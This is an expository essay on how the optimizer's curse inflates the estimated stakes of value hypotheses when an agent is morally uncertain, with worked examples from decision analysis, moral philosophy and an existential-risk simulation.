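# Overestimated stakes and the optimizer's curse when an agent is uncertain about its values

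## What are the stakes of a value hypothesis, and how do they enter a decision?

An agent is uncertain about its values when it gives some probability to each of several accounts of what is worth bringing about. The agent may be a person torn between moral theories, or an AI system whose designers could not settle on one objective. One widely discussed rule for choosing under this uncertainty weighs each account by its probability and its stakes, meaning how much the present choice matters if the account is correct. The agent can only estimate the stakes, and estimates contain error. When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. If the same happens with values, the account that determines the choice will tend to be one whose stakes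 the agent has overestimated.

In the constitution that describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, Anthropic asks for skill and judgment in real decisions, including where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement. The rule described here is one way to turn such a request into a calculation.

### The mixture

A *value hypothesis* is one candidate account of what the agent should value, in the form of a utility function over outcomes. The agent's *credence* in hypothesis i, p_i, is the probability it gives to that hypothesis, and the credences sum to one. The *stakes*, s_i, are what the agent stands to gain or lose in the present choice if hypothesis i is right: the gap between the best and the worst available action, on a scale that all the hypotheses share. What remains is the hypothesis's ranking of the actions, u_i(a), on a unit range from 0 for the worst available action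 to 1 for the best. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ_i p_i × s_i × u_i(a).

This sum is the *mixture*. A hypothesis's weight in it is its credence times its stakes, so a tenfold error in either distorts the weight equally. But unlike credences, which cannot exceed one, stakes have no upper limit.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, formalize the rule for an agent that learns by maximizing a numerical reward. They multiply the score that each moral theory gives an action in a given situation by the credence in that theory, then add up the results to get a reward that ordinary training methods can optimize. They point out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets a million times too much weight, even though no credence has changed. The sum makes sense only once the designer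 has put the theories on a common scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that anyone knows how to do this for theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology.

An agent that expects to learn more about its values has a reason to wait or ask. Without that expectation, its uncertainty does little to restrain it. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that a Bayesian agent that expects no future observation to shift its credences acts as if its utility function were the credence-weighted mixture of the candidates, however uncertain it is. The mixture favors compromise where one exists, but *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* judges this incentive fairly weak, because the action that scores highest on the mixture can still be terrible under one hypothesis if it brings a moderate gain under many others.

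### The parallel rule in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers call this rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's *choiceworthiness* according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that when theories are comparable, one should choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across them, weighting each theory by one's credence in it.

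*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) uses a lie to illustrate how stakes enter a decision. An agent has credence 1/3 in Kantian ethics and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, and can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. Lying is slightly better on the utilitarian theory, with an illustrative score of 2 compared with 1 for telling the truth. On the Kantian theory, telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100. The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4, and that of lying is (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. So the agent should tell the truth, even though she has credence 2/3 that she ought to lie.

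The mixture also describes this case. The Kantian stakes are 110, the distance from −100 to 10, and the utilitarian stakes are 1. Multiplying each by its credence gives about 36.7 for telling the truth and 0.7 for lying. The difference is 36, exactly the difference between the raw-score totals of 4 and −32. The two calculations must agree on the choice because converting raw scores to stakes and a unit range only subtracts the same constant from every action's total.

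The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a case against following the most probable theory regardless of how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and could do something that helps a human very slightly but harms those animals massively. The act is permissible under the most probable theory, but it looks reckless.

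MacAskill and his co-authors also argue from how people treat factual uncertainty. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she does not know whether her doubt is about the facts of chickens' experiences or the moral question of what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she has before she could decide. MacAskill and his co-authors find this bizarre, and conclude that maximizing expected value, the standard treatment of factual uncertainty, should also be the default for moral uncertainty. If uncertain values go into the same calculation as uncertain facts, estimates of moral stakes may be open to the same statistical faults as other estimates, a consequence they do not pursue there.

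Under this rule, a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false can determine the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the right-hand room. There is a 50% chance that four residents are still in the left-hand room, behind a closed door. The robot has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left-hand room because two expected lives outnumber one. It has credence 0.01 in a deontological theory with a near-absolute duty to save a person in evident danger.

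The utilitarian scores are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right; the deontological scores are −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. The deontological hypothesis, with credence 0.01 and stakes of 9,000, has outweighed the utilitarian one, with credence 0.99 and stakes of 1. Szabo and his co-authors call this *fanaticism* and regard it as a serious defect of the rule. They leave open how to arrive at the scores.

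### Where stakes estimates come from

The agent has only a *stakes estimate*, never the true stakes. The estimate usually combines a count of those affected, a judgment of how intensely the outcome affects them, a forecast of how long the effect lasts, and a conversion of the result to the shared scale.

The number of beings affected matters most on theories that add up welfare. Baker notes that on total welfarist consequentialism, where the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it, each additional being with positive welfare adds value without diminishing returns. Doubling the number of beings affected therefore doubles the stakes.

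Intensity is harder to estimate because no instrument measures it on a common scale. An agent could know exactly how many chickens are on a farm and still be very wrong about how an hour of a chicken's distress compares with an hour of a human's.

Duration has to be forecast. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) return to the robot, now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a store of insulin in another, which could treat dozens of people if the blockade holds. With limited time and computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will last, so saving the insulin appears to save more lives. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. The robot overestimated how many lives depended on the insulin because it overestimated how long the shortage would last.

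Szabo and Modgil give general reasons to expect trouble here. The number of possible actions grows combinatorially, and causal prediction takes a lot of computation both under uncertainty and in the presence of other agents. They respond by lowering the credence in the utilitarian theory only for the action whose evaluation is unreliable. Because credence and stakes are multiplied together, one could aim for much the same effect by cutting the stakes estimate instead.

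Conversion between theories is a source of error even for an agent that knows all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several methods, each with its own weakness. One looks for common ground. If two theories both value welfare and only one of them also values beauty, a unit of welfare can serve as the shared unit. That works for theories with overlapping values and offers little help between, say, utilitarianism and Kant. Another posits a universal scale of choiceworthiness, though it is not obvious that rival theories use the same one. Statistical methods equalize the spread of scores across theories, and then the answer depends on which set of options the agent measures the spread over. (Some philosophers hold that no such comparison is possible at all, in which case the mixture has no meaning.)

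Sometimes a theory implies its own exchange rate. If it forbids killing an innocent person except to save 1,000 or more, one can count a killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. But if a defender of the theory is unsure whether the threshold is 300 or 3,000, their estimate of the stakes can vary by a factor of ten.

An estimate from MacAskill and his co-authors illustrates how precisely stakes can be compared. They compare the stakes if Peter Singer is right that affluent people must give much of their income to relieve extreme poverty with the stakes if he is wrong and they may as well keep the money. Saving a child's life through a charity cost about $3,200 at the time. On the common-sense view, it would be wrong to let a drowning child die to keep that sum, and it still seems wrong if spending it would give only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. At one in a hundred, this is less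 clear. So the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong, and perhaps less than a hundred times.

If the agent's credence in Singer's conclusion is above 10%, she should give, and if it is below 1%, she may keep the money. Between those values, the answer depends on where in that tenfold range the true ratio lies. The authors call the argument very rough, even though they set out to produce a number and were careful about it. The −10,000 in the robot's deontological theory came from analogy with figures in similar scenarios in the literature.

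### Unbiased, additive and multiplicative error

A hypothesis has true stakes t, which the agent estimates as s. The estimate is *unbiased* if, for any given t, the mean of s over many repetitions of the estimating procedure equals t. Individual estimates may still be badly wrong.

Error is *additive* when the estimate equals the truth plus noise, s = t + e, and unbiased when e has mean zero. In the simplest case, e has the same spread at all stakes, so an agent that is typically off by 5 when the true stakes are 10 is also off by about 5 when they are 1,000. This constant spread is more realistic for a weighing scale than for most moral estimates.

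Error is *multiplicative* when the estimate equals the truth times a random factor, s = t × m. It is unbiased when m has mean one. Errors in stakes estimates probably tend to be of this kind, because under an additive theory the stakes are the product of count, intensity, duration and the conversion rate. If each of the four is too high by a factor of two, the estimate is too high by a factor of sixteen. An estimator that is equally likely to double or halve the truth has an average factor of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so it is biased upward by 25% even though it looks balanced. To be unbiased, it would have to halve twice as often as it doubles. Taking logarithms turns multiplicative error into additive error, log s = log t + log m, so results about one kind can often be carried over to the other.

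Unbiasedness is a statement about estimates, given the truth. It leaves open what the truth is likely to be, given a high estimate, and this is where selection does its damage. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it to steer by. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define *regressional Goodhart* as the form in which selecting for a high value of an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Their model is

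proxy = goal + noise,

with noise from a normal distribution. A case with a very high proxy value probably has a high goal value, but it probably also has a large positive noise term, so one should expect the goal to fall short of the proxy. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, lists the optimizer's curse as an example. Regressional Goodhart needs nothing beyond noise and selection, whereas in the extremal kind the relation between proxy and goal itself breaks down at extreme values, in the causal kind an intervention on the proxy fails to move the goal, and in the adversarial kind another agent with different aims exploits the proxy.

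Manheim and Garrabrant were writing about metrics in general. When their model is applied to value hypotheses, the stakes estimate is the proxy and the true stakes are the goal. If the error is multiplicative, the model describes the logarithms of both. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* defends averaging over possible utility functions even in situations that seem to invite Goodhart effects, but grants that the problem remains if the average leaves out some of the key variables.

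### A running example

Suppose an agent has two value hypotheses. The common hypothesis has credence 0.95 and estimated stakes of 10. The rare hypothesis has credence 0.05 and estimated stakes of 1,000. Action A is best under the common hypothesis and worst under the rare one, and action B is the reverse. The agent can take only one of them, and no compromise is available.

| | Common hypothesis | Rare hypothesis | Total |
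|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Estimated stakes | 10 | 1,000 | |
| Contribution to action A | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Contribution to action B | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The agent takes action B, although it is 95% confident that A is better, because the unlikely hypothesis outweighs the likely one by more than five to one.

Szabo and colleagues would see fanaticism in this choice, while someone moved by the case of the harmed animals might see proper care over a grave possibility. That dispute would exist even if both stakes figures were exactly right. But the 1,000 is an estimate based on a count, a forecast and a conversion, and an agent that first moved it towards a more typical figure might choose A.

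## Why does the winning hypothesis tend to be one whose stakes were overestimated?

Even if an agent reached the figure of 1,000 by an unbiased procedure, it would have reason to suspect that the figure is too high. The rare hypothesis decided the choice because its estimate was large, and selecting for large estimates also selects for overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it holds in decision analysis, the practice of ranking options by their calculated value.

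### The theorem

Suppose there are n options. Option i has a true value μ_i, which an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, and an estimate V_i, which the actual analysis finds. In the paper's illustration, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), a $50,000 consulting study produces the estimates, and calculating the true value might cost millions. The estimates are unbiased, so for any given set of true values the mean of V_i is μ_i.

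Call the option with the highest estimate w, for winner, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. They may be the same option. The proof that Ben-Haim gives has four steps:

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have won: V_w ≥ V_b.
2. No option is truly worth more than the best one: μ_w ≤ μ_b.
3. Subtracting the true values from the estimates therefore gives V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b.
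4. The true values alone determine which option is b, so noise plays no part in selecting it, and V_b − μ_b averages zero. The average of V_w − μ_w must then be zero or more.

This average is the *expected disappointment*. It is strictly positive whenever noise has some chance of lifting another option's estimate above the best option's. The proof assumes only that the estimates are right on average, so the errors can be non-normal, correlated or unequal in size.

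One can also split the winner's overestimate into parts:

V_w − μ_w = (V_b − μ_b) + (V_w − V_b) + (μ_b − μ_w).

The error in the best option's estimate, V_b − μ_b, averages zero. The term V_w − V_b is the winner's estimated lead over the best option, and μ_b − μ_w is the true value the decision maker gives up by not choosing b. If all the options are equally good, she gives up nothing, and all of her disappointment comes from the estimated lead.

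So disappointment doesn't necessarily mean that she chose badly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. A 2007 paper on decision trees by the post's author, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had described the effect independently. An analyst who picks the better-looking of two options at each of many branches, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree, gets an answer that is too high. The choice can also go wrong when the estimates differ in reliability. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) finds that always picking the highest estimate can do unboundedly worse than the best policy, even with unbiased noise.

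In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, had already described a related effect, the *winner's curse*, in auctions for offshore oil leases. If every company bids its own unbiased estimate of what a lease is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. The optimizer's curse differs in that one decision maker estimates many different objects, rather than many bidders estimating the same one. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about *postdecision surprise*, the difference between what a decision maker gets and what she estimated, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term. *The Optimizer's Curse* also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an apparent bias in the revenue estimates for capital investment projects.

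### How large is the disappointment?

Smith and Winkler began with three options that each have a true value of zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's estimate, the largest of the three, averages 0.85. This gap scales with the size of the errors and doesn't depend on the options' shared true value. So for any three equally good options whose estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 85% of that standard deviation.

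The expected overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options it is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

A reader of that post objected that options of equal value are a corner case, and another added that the curse matters less the more the true values vary. Smith and Winkler had already granted that equal values are in a sense the worst case, and had also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment figures they published for this simulation were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them after a reader noticed the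 error.

| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment still falls as the spacing between options grows, but much more slowly than in the 2006 figures. At a spacing of 1.0, the decision maker chooses the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 printed in 2006.

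Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model and do not describe it further. The printed numbers closely match the winner's average lead over the best option, V_w − V_b, which omits the true value lost through wrong choices. At a spacing of 2.0, for instance, the decision maker chooses wrongly 8% of the time and nearly always loses 2 when she does. The average loss is therefore 0.16, which is the difference between the printed 0.05 and the corrected 0.21.

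These simulations use independent errors, but errors often have a common source. For example, estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all rely on one figure for the amount of oil in the ground. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options. The estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because it is too low only when both estimates are. If the errors always move together, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. Positive correlation therefore reduces the curse, and negative correlation should increase it.

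Stakes estimates probably have some errors that are shared across hypotheses and some that are specific to each one. If chickens matter under two hypotheses, both estimates may rely on the same count of chickens, so an error in the count would move them together. The conversion of each hypothesis to the shared scale is more likely to have its own error.

### From options to value hypotheses

Smith and Winkler's examples are business decisions, such as oil fields and research projects, and extending their theorem to value hypotheses takes a short inference. Hypothesis i has true stakes t_i and estimated stakes s_i, and we assume for now that its credence p_i contains no error. Its estimated weight in the mixture is p_i × s_i and its true weight is p_i × t_i. If s_i is an unbiased estimate of t_i, then the estimated weight is an unbiased estimate of the true weight, so the theorem applies with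 weights in place of the options' values. On average, the hypothesis with the greatest estimated weight has a smaller true weight than the agent thinks, and because the credence contains no error, the whole difference comes from overestimated stakes.

The theorem also applies to actions. If the agent ranks the actions correctly under each hypothesis, an action's total in the mixture is an unbiased estimate of its true total, and the action with the highest estimate will tend to be worth less than its estimate. When each hypothesis favors a different action and no compromise is available, as with actions A and B in the running example, choosing an action amounts to choosing a hypothesis.

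When the errors are independent, the average stakes estimate for each hypothesis is above the truth in the cases where that hypothesis wins. This is because a hypothesis is more likely to win when its estimate is high, so the cases where it wins include a disproportionate share of high estimates.

In the running example, suppose the rare hypothesis's true stakes are 100, not 1,000, and the agent knows the common hypothesis's stakes exactly. With credence 0.05, the rare hypothesis has a true weight of 5, against 9.5 for the common one, so it ought to lose. Because 0.05 × 190 = 9.5, it wins only if the agent estimates its stakes at more than 190, which is 1.9 times their true value. If its true stakes were 1,000, it would win with almost any reasonable estimate, and its winning would be weak evidence about the error in that estimate.

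The inference assumes that the stakes have a true value, which the estimate can miss. Even in decision analysis, Smith and Winkler mention an objection to the phrase "true value", because such a value is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. The objection is stronger here because even unlimited analysis might never settle the conversion between theories. If there is no correct conversion, the theorem applies only to the parts of the estimate that have a right answer.

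If a company makes a fresh set of estimates for every investment, its average disappointment will approach the expected figure over many investments. An agent may instead settle on one judgment of how much a chicken's distress matters and use it in thousands of choices. If that judgment is too high, it is too high every time, and the errors do not average out over the agent's life. For such an agent, the expected disappointment is an average over the estimates it might have arrived at, rather than over its choices.

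Arbital's article *Goodhart's Curse* extends the optimizer's curse to AI alignment. It considers an AI system whose utility function U is an estimate of people's actual values V. Even if U is locally unbiased, a search for high values of U will favor outcomes where U exceeds V. The problem remains when the system is morally uncertain and avoids actions that might be bad, because the search will also favor cases where the system has underestimated its own uncertainty. Selection works the same way on errors in stakes, although these concern how much weight a whole account of value receives rather than how good an outcome is.

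### Three hypotheses with equal stakes

Suppose an agent gives credence 1/3 to each of three value hypotheses, and each truly has stakes of 100. The agent's errors are multiplicative and *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution. Each estimate is the truth times an independent factor

m = exp(Z − 1/2),

where Z is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of m then has standard deviation 1. Subtracting 1/2 makes the mean of m exactly 1, because the mean of exp(Z) is exp(1/2), so the estimates are unbiased. Most of them are nonetheless too low. The median factor is 0.61, and 69% of factors fall below 1; the occasional large overestimate brings the mean back up.

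For example, draws of 0.9, −0.2 and −1.1 give factors of about 1.49, 0.50 and 0.20. The agent then estimates the stakes at 149, 50 and 20, so one hypothesis seems to have three times the stakes of the next highest, even though the true stakes of all three are equal.

To get the average, start from the distribution of the largest of n independent draws. If a single factor falls below x with probability F(x), all n of them do so with probability F(x)^n. The density of the largest is therefore n × F(x)^(n−1) × f(x), where f is the density of a single factor. Multiplying by x and integrating gives the winner's average factor, which for these lognormal errors simplifies to

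n × E[Φ(Z + 1)^(n−1)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. With three hypotheses the expectation is about 0.634, and three times that is 1.90. The winner's estimated stakes average about 190 when the truth is 100.

The three factors add up to 3 on average, and the winner's averages 1.9, so the other two average 0.55 each. Three hypotheses whose true stakes are all 100 therefore appear, on average, to have stakes of 190, 55 and 55.

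The winner's error varies widely around its mean. About a third of the time, all three factors are below 1, so the agent underestimates even the winner's stakes. The median estimate of the winner's stakes is about 1.4 times the truth, and rarer, larger errors raise the mean to 1.9. The mean is about 1.45 if the logarithm of the error has standard deviation 0.5, and about 2.6 if it has standard deviation 2. The mean can never exceed 3, because the largest of three positive factors cannot exceed their sum, which averages 3.

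That limit and the average both rise with the number of hypotheses. Suppose the agent thinks of a fourth hypothesis with the same true stakes and divides its credence equally among the four. The winning estimate rises if the new estimate is higher than all the existing ones and otherwise stays the same, while the true stakes remain 100.

In the density formula, the factor n × F(x)^(n−1) is how many times as common an error of size x is in the winner as in a single estimate. With three hypotheses, errors below the 58th percentile are rarer in the winner and errors above it are more common, up to three times as common at the very top. With ten hypotheses, the dividing line is the 77th percentile, and the most extreme overestimates are up to ten times as common.

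| Equally good options or hypotheses | Normal errors: expected disappointment, in standard deviations | Lognormal errors: winner's average estimate divided by the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 |
| 30 | about 2 | 5.4 |

The largest error grows faster when extreme errors are more common, and they are more common under a lognormal distribution than a normal one. The figures in the table also depend on each new hypothesis having an independent error. If an agent splits utilitarianism into ten minor variants, their errors will not be independent, because the variants would rely on mostly the same counts and forecasts.

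Hypotheses rarely have equal true weights. Smith and Winkler's simulation of spaced options also applies to unequal weights, because taking logarithms does not change which hypothesis ranks first. If the true weights of three hypotheses differ by a factor of about 2.7 from one to the next, and the errors are as before, the logarithms of the weights are one standard deviation apart, and the hypothesis with the largest true weight wins 73% of the time. With factors of about 7.4 it wins 92% of the time, and with factors of about 20, 98%. An agent with errors of this size can therefore usually identify the weightiest hypothesis if it outweighs the next one twentyfold, but not reliably if it outweighs it threefold.

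### Errors in credence and errors in scale

The agent may also misjudge its credences. If the errors in credence and stakes are independent and each is unbiased, the product of the estimated credence and stakes is still unbiased and the theorem still holds. The winner will then tend to be a hypothesis whose credence, stakes or both the agent has overestimated. Because credences must sum to one, overestimating one means underestimating at least one other. The errors in credence therefore tend to be negatively correlated across hypotheses, which by Smith and Winkler's reasoning should make the disappointment somewhat larger.

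The main difference between errors in credence and errors in stakes is how large they can be. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.05 in a hypothesis, overestimating that credence can multiply the hypothesis's weight by at most twenty, since the agent can't be more than certain. Overestimates of stakes have no such limit. Overestimating three factors in the stakes tenfold each makes the weight a thousand times too high, and the error could be another thousand times larger. The agent can also raise one stakes estimate without lowering another, whereas raising one credence means lowering others.

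The ceiling on credence protects the agent less than it might seem to, because it limits a hypothesis's own weight but not its advantage over its rivals. If the agent raises its credence in the rare hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.99, its credence in the common hypothesis falls from 0.95 to 0.01, and the ratio between the two changes by a factor of almost 1,900. An agent that makes this mistake is at least nearly certain of the rare hypothesis, which might prompt it to check its reasoning. An error in stakes can cause the same reversal while the agent still believes the rare hypothesis is 95% likely to be false.

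A credence can't exceed one, but that limit does little to prevent overestimates of very improbable hypotheses. If the evidence supports a credence of one in a million and the agent assigns one in a thousand, the credence is a thousand times too high but still looks modest. Fanaticism arises from hypotheses of this kind, and the weight an agent gives them can be far off because of errors in both their credence and the scale of their stakes.

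A reader commenting on Arbital's article notes that when the quantity of interest has an upper limit and the noise does not, the candidates that look most promising will be those with the most noise, given enough candidates. This may apply to stakes. A choice can affect only so many beings for so long, so on many hypotheses its true stakes have some maximum, even if the agent does not know it. Any estimate above that maximum is an overestimate, and the more hypotheses the agent considers, the more likely the winning hypothesis is to have such an estimate.

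## When does an overestimate change what the agent does?

An agent can overestimate the stakes of the winning hypothesis and still choose the right action. In the running example, action B is right whenever the rare hypothesis's true stakes are above 190. If the agent estimates them at 1,000 and they are really 500, B will be worth less than the agent expected, but a perfect estimate would have led to the same choice. The overestimate changes the agent's choice only if it is more than about 5.3 times the true stakes.

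When an overestimate changes the choice, the agent loses the difference between the true weights of the two hypotheses. If the true stakes are 180, the rare hypothesis has a true weight of 9 and the common one has 9.5, so choosing B loses only 0.5. If the true stakes are 20, the rare hypothesis has a true weight of 1, so choosing B loses 8.5. The loss is therefore small when a small error is enough to change the choice.

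### Equal and unequal reliability

Suppose an agent gives several value hypotheses equal credence, starts with the same expectations about the stakes under each, and estimates those stakes with normal errors of the same typical size. To correct for the optimizer's curse, it replaces each estimate with the posterior mean, which is the expected true value given both the prior and the estimate. This moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the same prior mean. The highest estimate comes down but remains the highest, so an agent that knows about the curse makes the same choice as one that doesn't.

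This holds only if the credences are equal. In the running example, the common hypothesis has 19 times the credence of the rare one, so B is right only if the rare hypothesis has more than 19 times the stakes. The estimated ratio is 100. If both estimates are equally unreliable, and the agent moves each of them halfway to a typical figure on a logarithmic scale, the ratio falls to 10. The rare hypothesis still has the higher estimated stakes, but it now has less weight than the common one, so the agent should choose A.

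When some estimates of the stakes are less reliable than others, correcting for this can reverse their order. Suppose stakes are measured relative to a typical value of 0, and the agent's prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The agent estimates the stakes of one hypothesis at 5, with an error of standard deviation 1, and those of another at 8, with an error of standard deviation 3. The posterior mean is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the first estimate and 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%, of the second. The expected true stakes are therefore 4.0 and about 2.5, so the agent should favor the hypothesis with the lower estimate.

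Under this prior, true stakes of 8 would be four standard deviations above the mean. An estimate of 8 is much more likely to come from a large error than from exceptional stakes, at least when errors of 3 are ordinary. The second estimate would have to reach 13 to tie with the first.

The stakes are probably much harder to estimate under some value hypotheses than under others. The stakes of keeping a promise to a friend depend on a few people and a short period. If a hypothesis gives weight to insects, or to people living thousands of years from now, the agent needs a count, a judgment of intensity and a forecast to estimate the stakes, and each could be wrong by a large factor. If the agent acts on all its estimates without correcting for error, hypotheses of the second kind will determine its choices more often than they should.

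### When a very high estimate is a sign of unreliability

The agent in the last example knew how reliable each estimate was. Often an agent won't know this, and then the size of an estimate is evidence about its reliability. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied this problem for people and firms, whose skill has to be inferred from their performance. They found that the top performers may have lower expected skill than those just below them.

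In the first model, agents go through 50 rounds that each end in success or failure. An agent's chance of success depends on its skill and its previous outcome, so one success makes another more likely. Most agents have close to average skill. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post that describes the models, explains that without this reinforcement the number of successes rises in a straight line with skill. With strong reinforcement, the agents with the most successes have lower average skill than agents with somewhat fewer. Likewise, the worst performers are not the least skilled. A second model uses random noise instead of reinforcement and gives similar results.

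Oikofuge's explanation is that highly skilled agents are rare and have little room to improve, so moderately skilled agents who had good luck outnumber them at the top. That can't be the whole explanation, because when noise is normal and equal across agents, as in the previous section's models, higher performance always implies higher expected skill. In his own summary, Denrell emphasizes that extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics. *A normative theory of luck* likewise attributes the greatest successes to exceptional circumstances, in which early luck can overwhelm merit.

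The same reversal can happen with stakes. Suppose the prior is still normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, but half of the agent's estimates have errors of standard deviation 1 and half have errors of standard deviation 6. The agent can't tell which are which.

| Estimated stakes | Chance that the estimate is a reliable one | Expected true stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.6 |
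| 6 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 12 | below 0.1% | 1.2 |

The reliable procedure almost never produces an estimate of 8, so an estimate that high almost certainly came from the unreliable one. The agent should discount it heavily and prefer a hypothesis with an estimate of 4. Above 8, the expected true stakes rise again, but slowly, and they don't match those for an estimate of 4 until the estimate reaches about 16. A higher estimate can imply lower expected stakes only when the procedures differ greatly in reliability. If the unreliable procedure's errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 6, the expected true stakes rise with the estimate throughout.

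Some evidence of the effect comes from outside models. Oikofuge describes a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol that compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military conscription. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This is closer to a plateau than to the reversal in Denrell and Liu's model. A cognitive test also leaves out much of what makes people good at their jobs.

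According to Denrell and Liu, whether higher performance indicates higher skill depends on whether skill alone could produce an extreme performance or luck is needed too. Similarly, an enormous estimate of the stakes is no reason for suspicion if value hypotheses often really do have stakes that large.

Reinforcement may also affect moral estimates. Denrell and Liu's later paper, *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, shows that a higher market share can indicate lower expected quality when consumers care about popularity as well as quality. A high early estimate of a hypothesis's stakes could similarly attract attention and lead others to repeat it. An agent that counts the repetitions as independent confirmation would then be most confident in some of its worst estimates.

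### An application to existential risk

These models use convenient numbers, and the errors in real moral estimates could be much larger or smaller. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) tried to put realistic figures into such a model. It simulates a researcher who ranks existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity, by their estimated probability of causing extinction. The researcher estimates probabilities rather than stakes, but people often arrive at both by multiplying several uncertain factors.

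The simulation has three steps:

1. Draw a threat's true probability from a power law, under which a threat ten times as dangerous is ten times as rare. The exponent is 2, and the minimum is one in ten million.
2. Multiply it by a lognormal error with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. About 68% of estimates are then within a factor of 100 of the truth. The spread comes from disagreement in expert surveys.
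3. Repeat this for 100 threats and pick the one with the highest estimate.

Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of 60,000, rounded down to 50,000 in the post's title. A threat that appeared to have a probability of about one in a hundred typically had a true probability of about one in a million. With ten threats the factor was around 1,000, and with a thousand threats it was around a million. Each additional order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the error multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100.

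Selection only partly explains these figures. An estimate that is equally likely to be 100 times too high or 100 times too low is too high on average. When the errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average error factor is about 40,000, because rare, enormous overestimates dominate the average. Dividing every estimate by 40,000 would remove this bias and reduce the top threat's median overestimate to a factor of about 1.5, though the mean would still be much higher.

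Dividing all the estimates by the same number would also leave the ranking unchanged. The factor of 60,000 therefore measures how far the top estimate exceeds the true value, and is not by itself a reason to choose a different threat. A commenter, MaxReith, says that in the basic model the top estimate is probably far too high and probably doesn't belong to the most dangerous threat, but choosing that threat is still the best the researcher can do.

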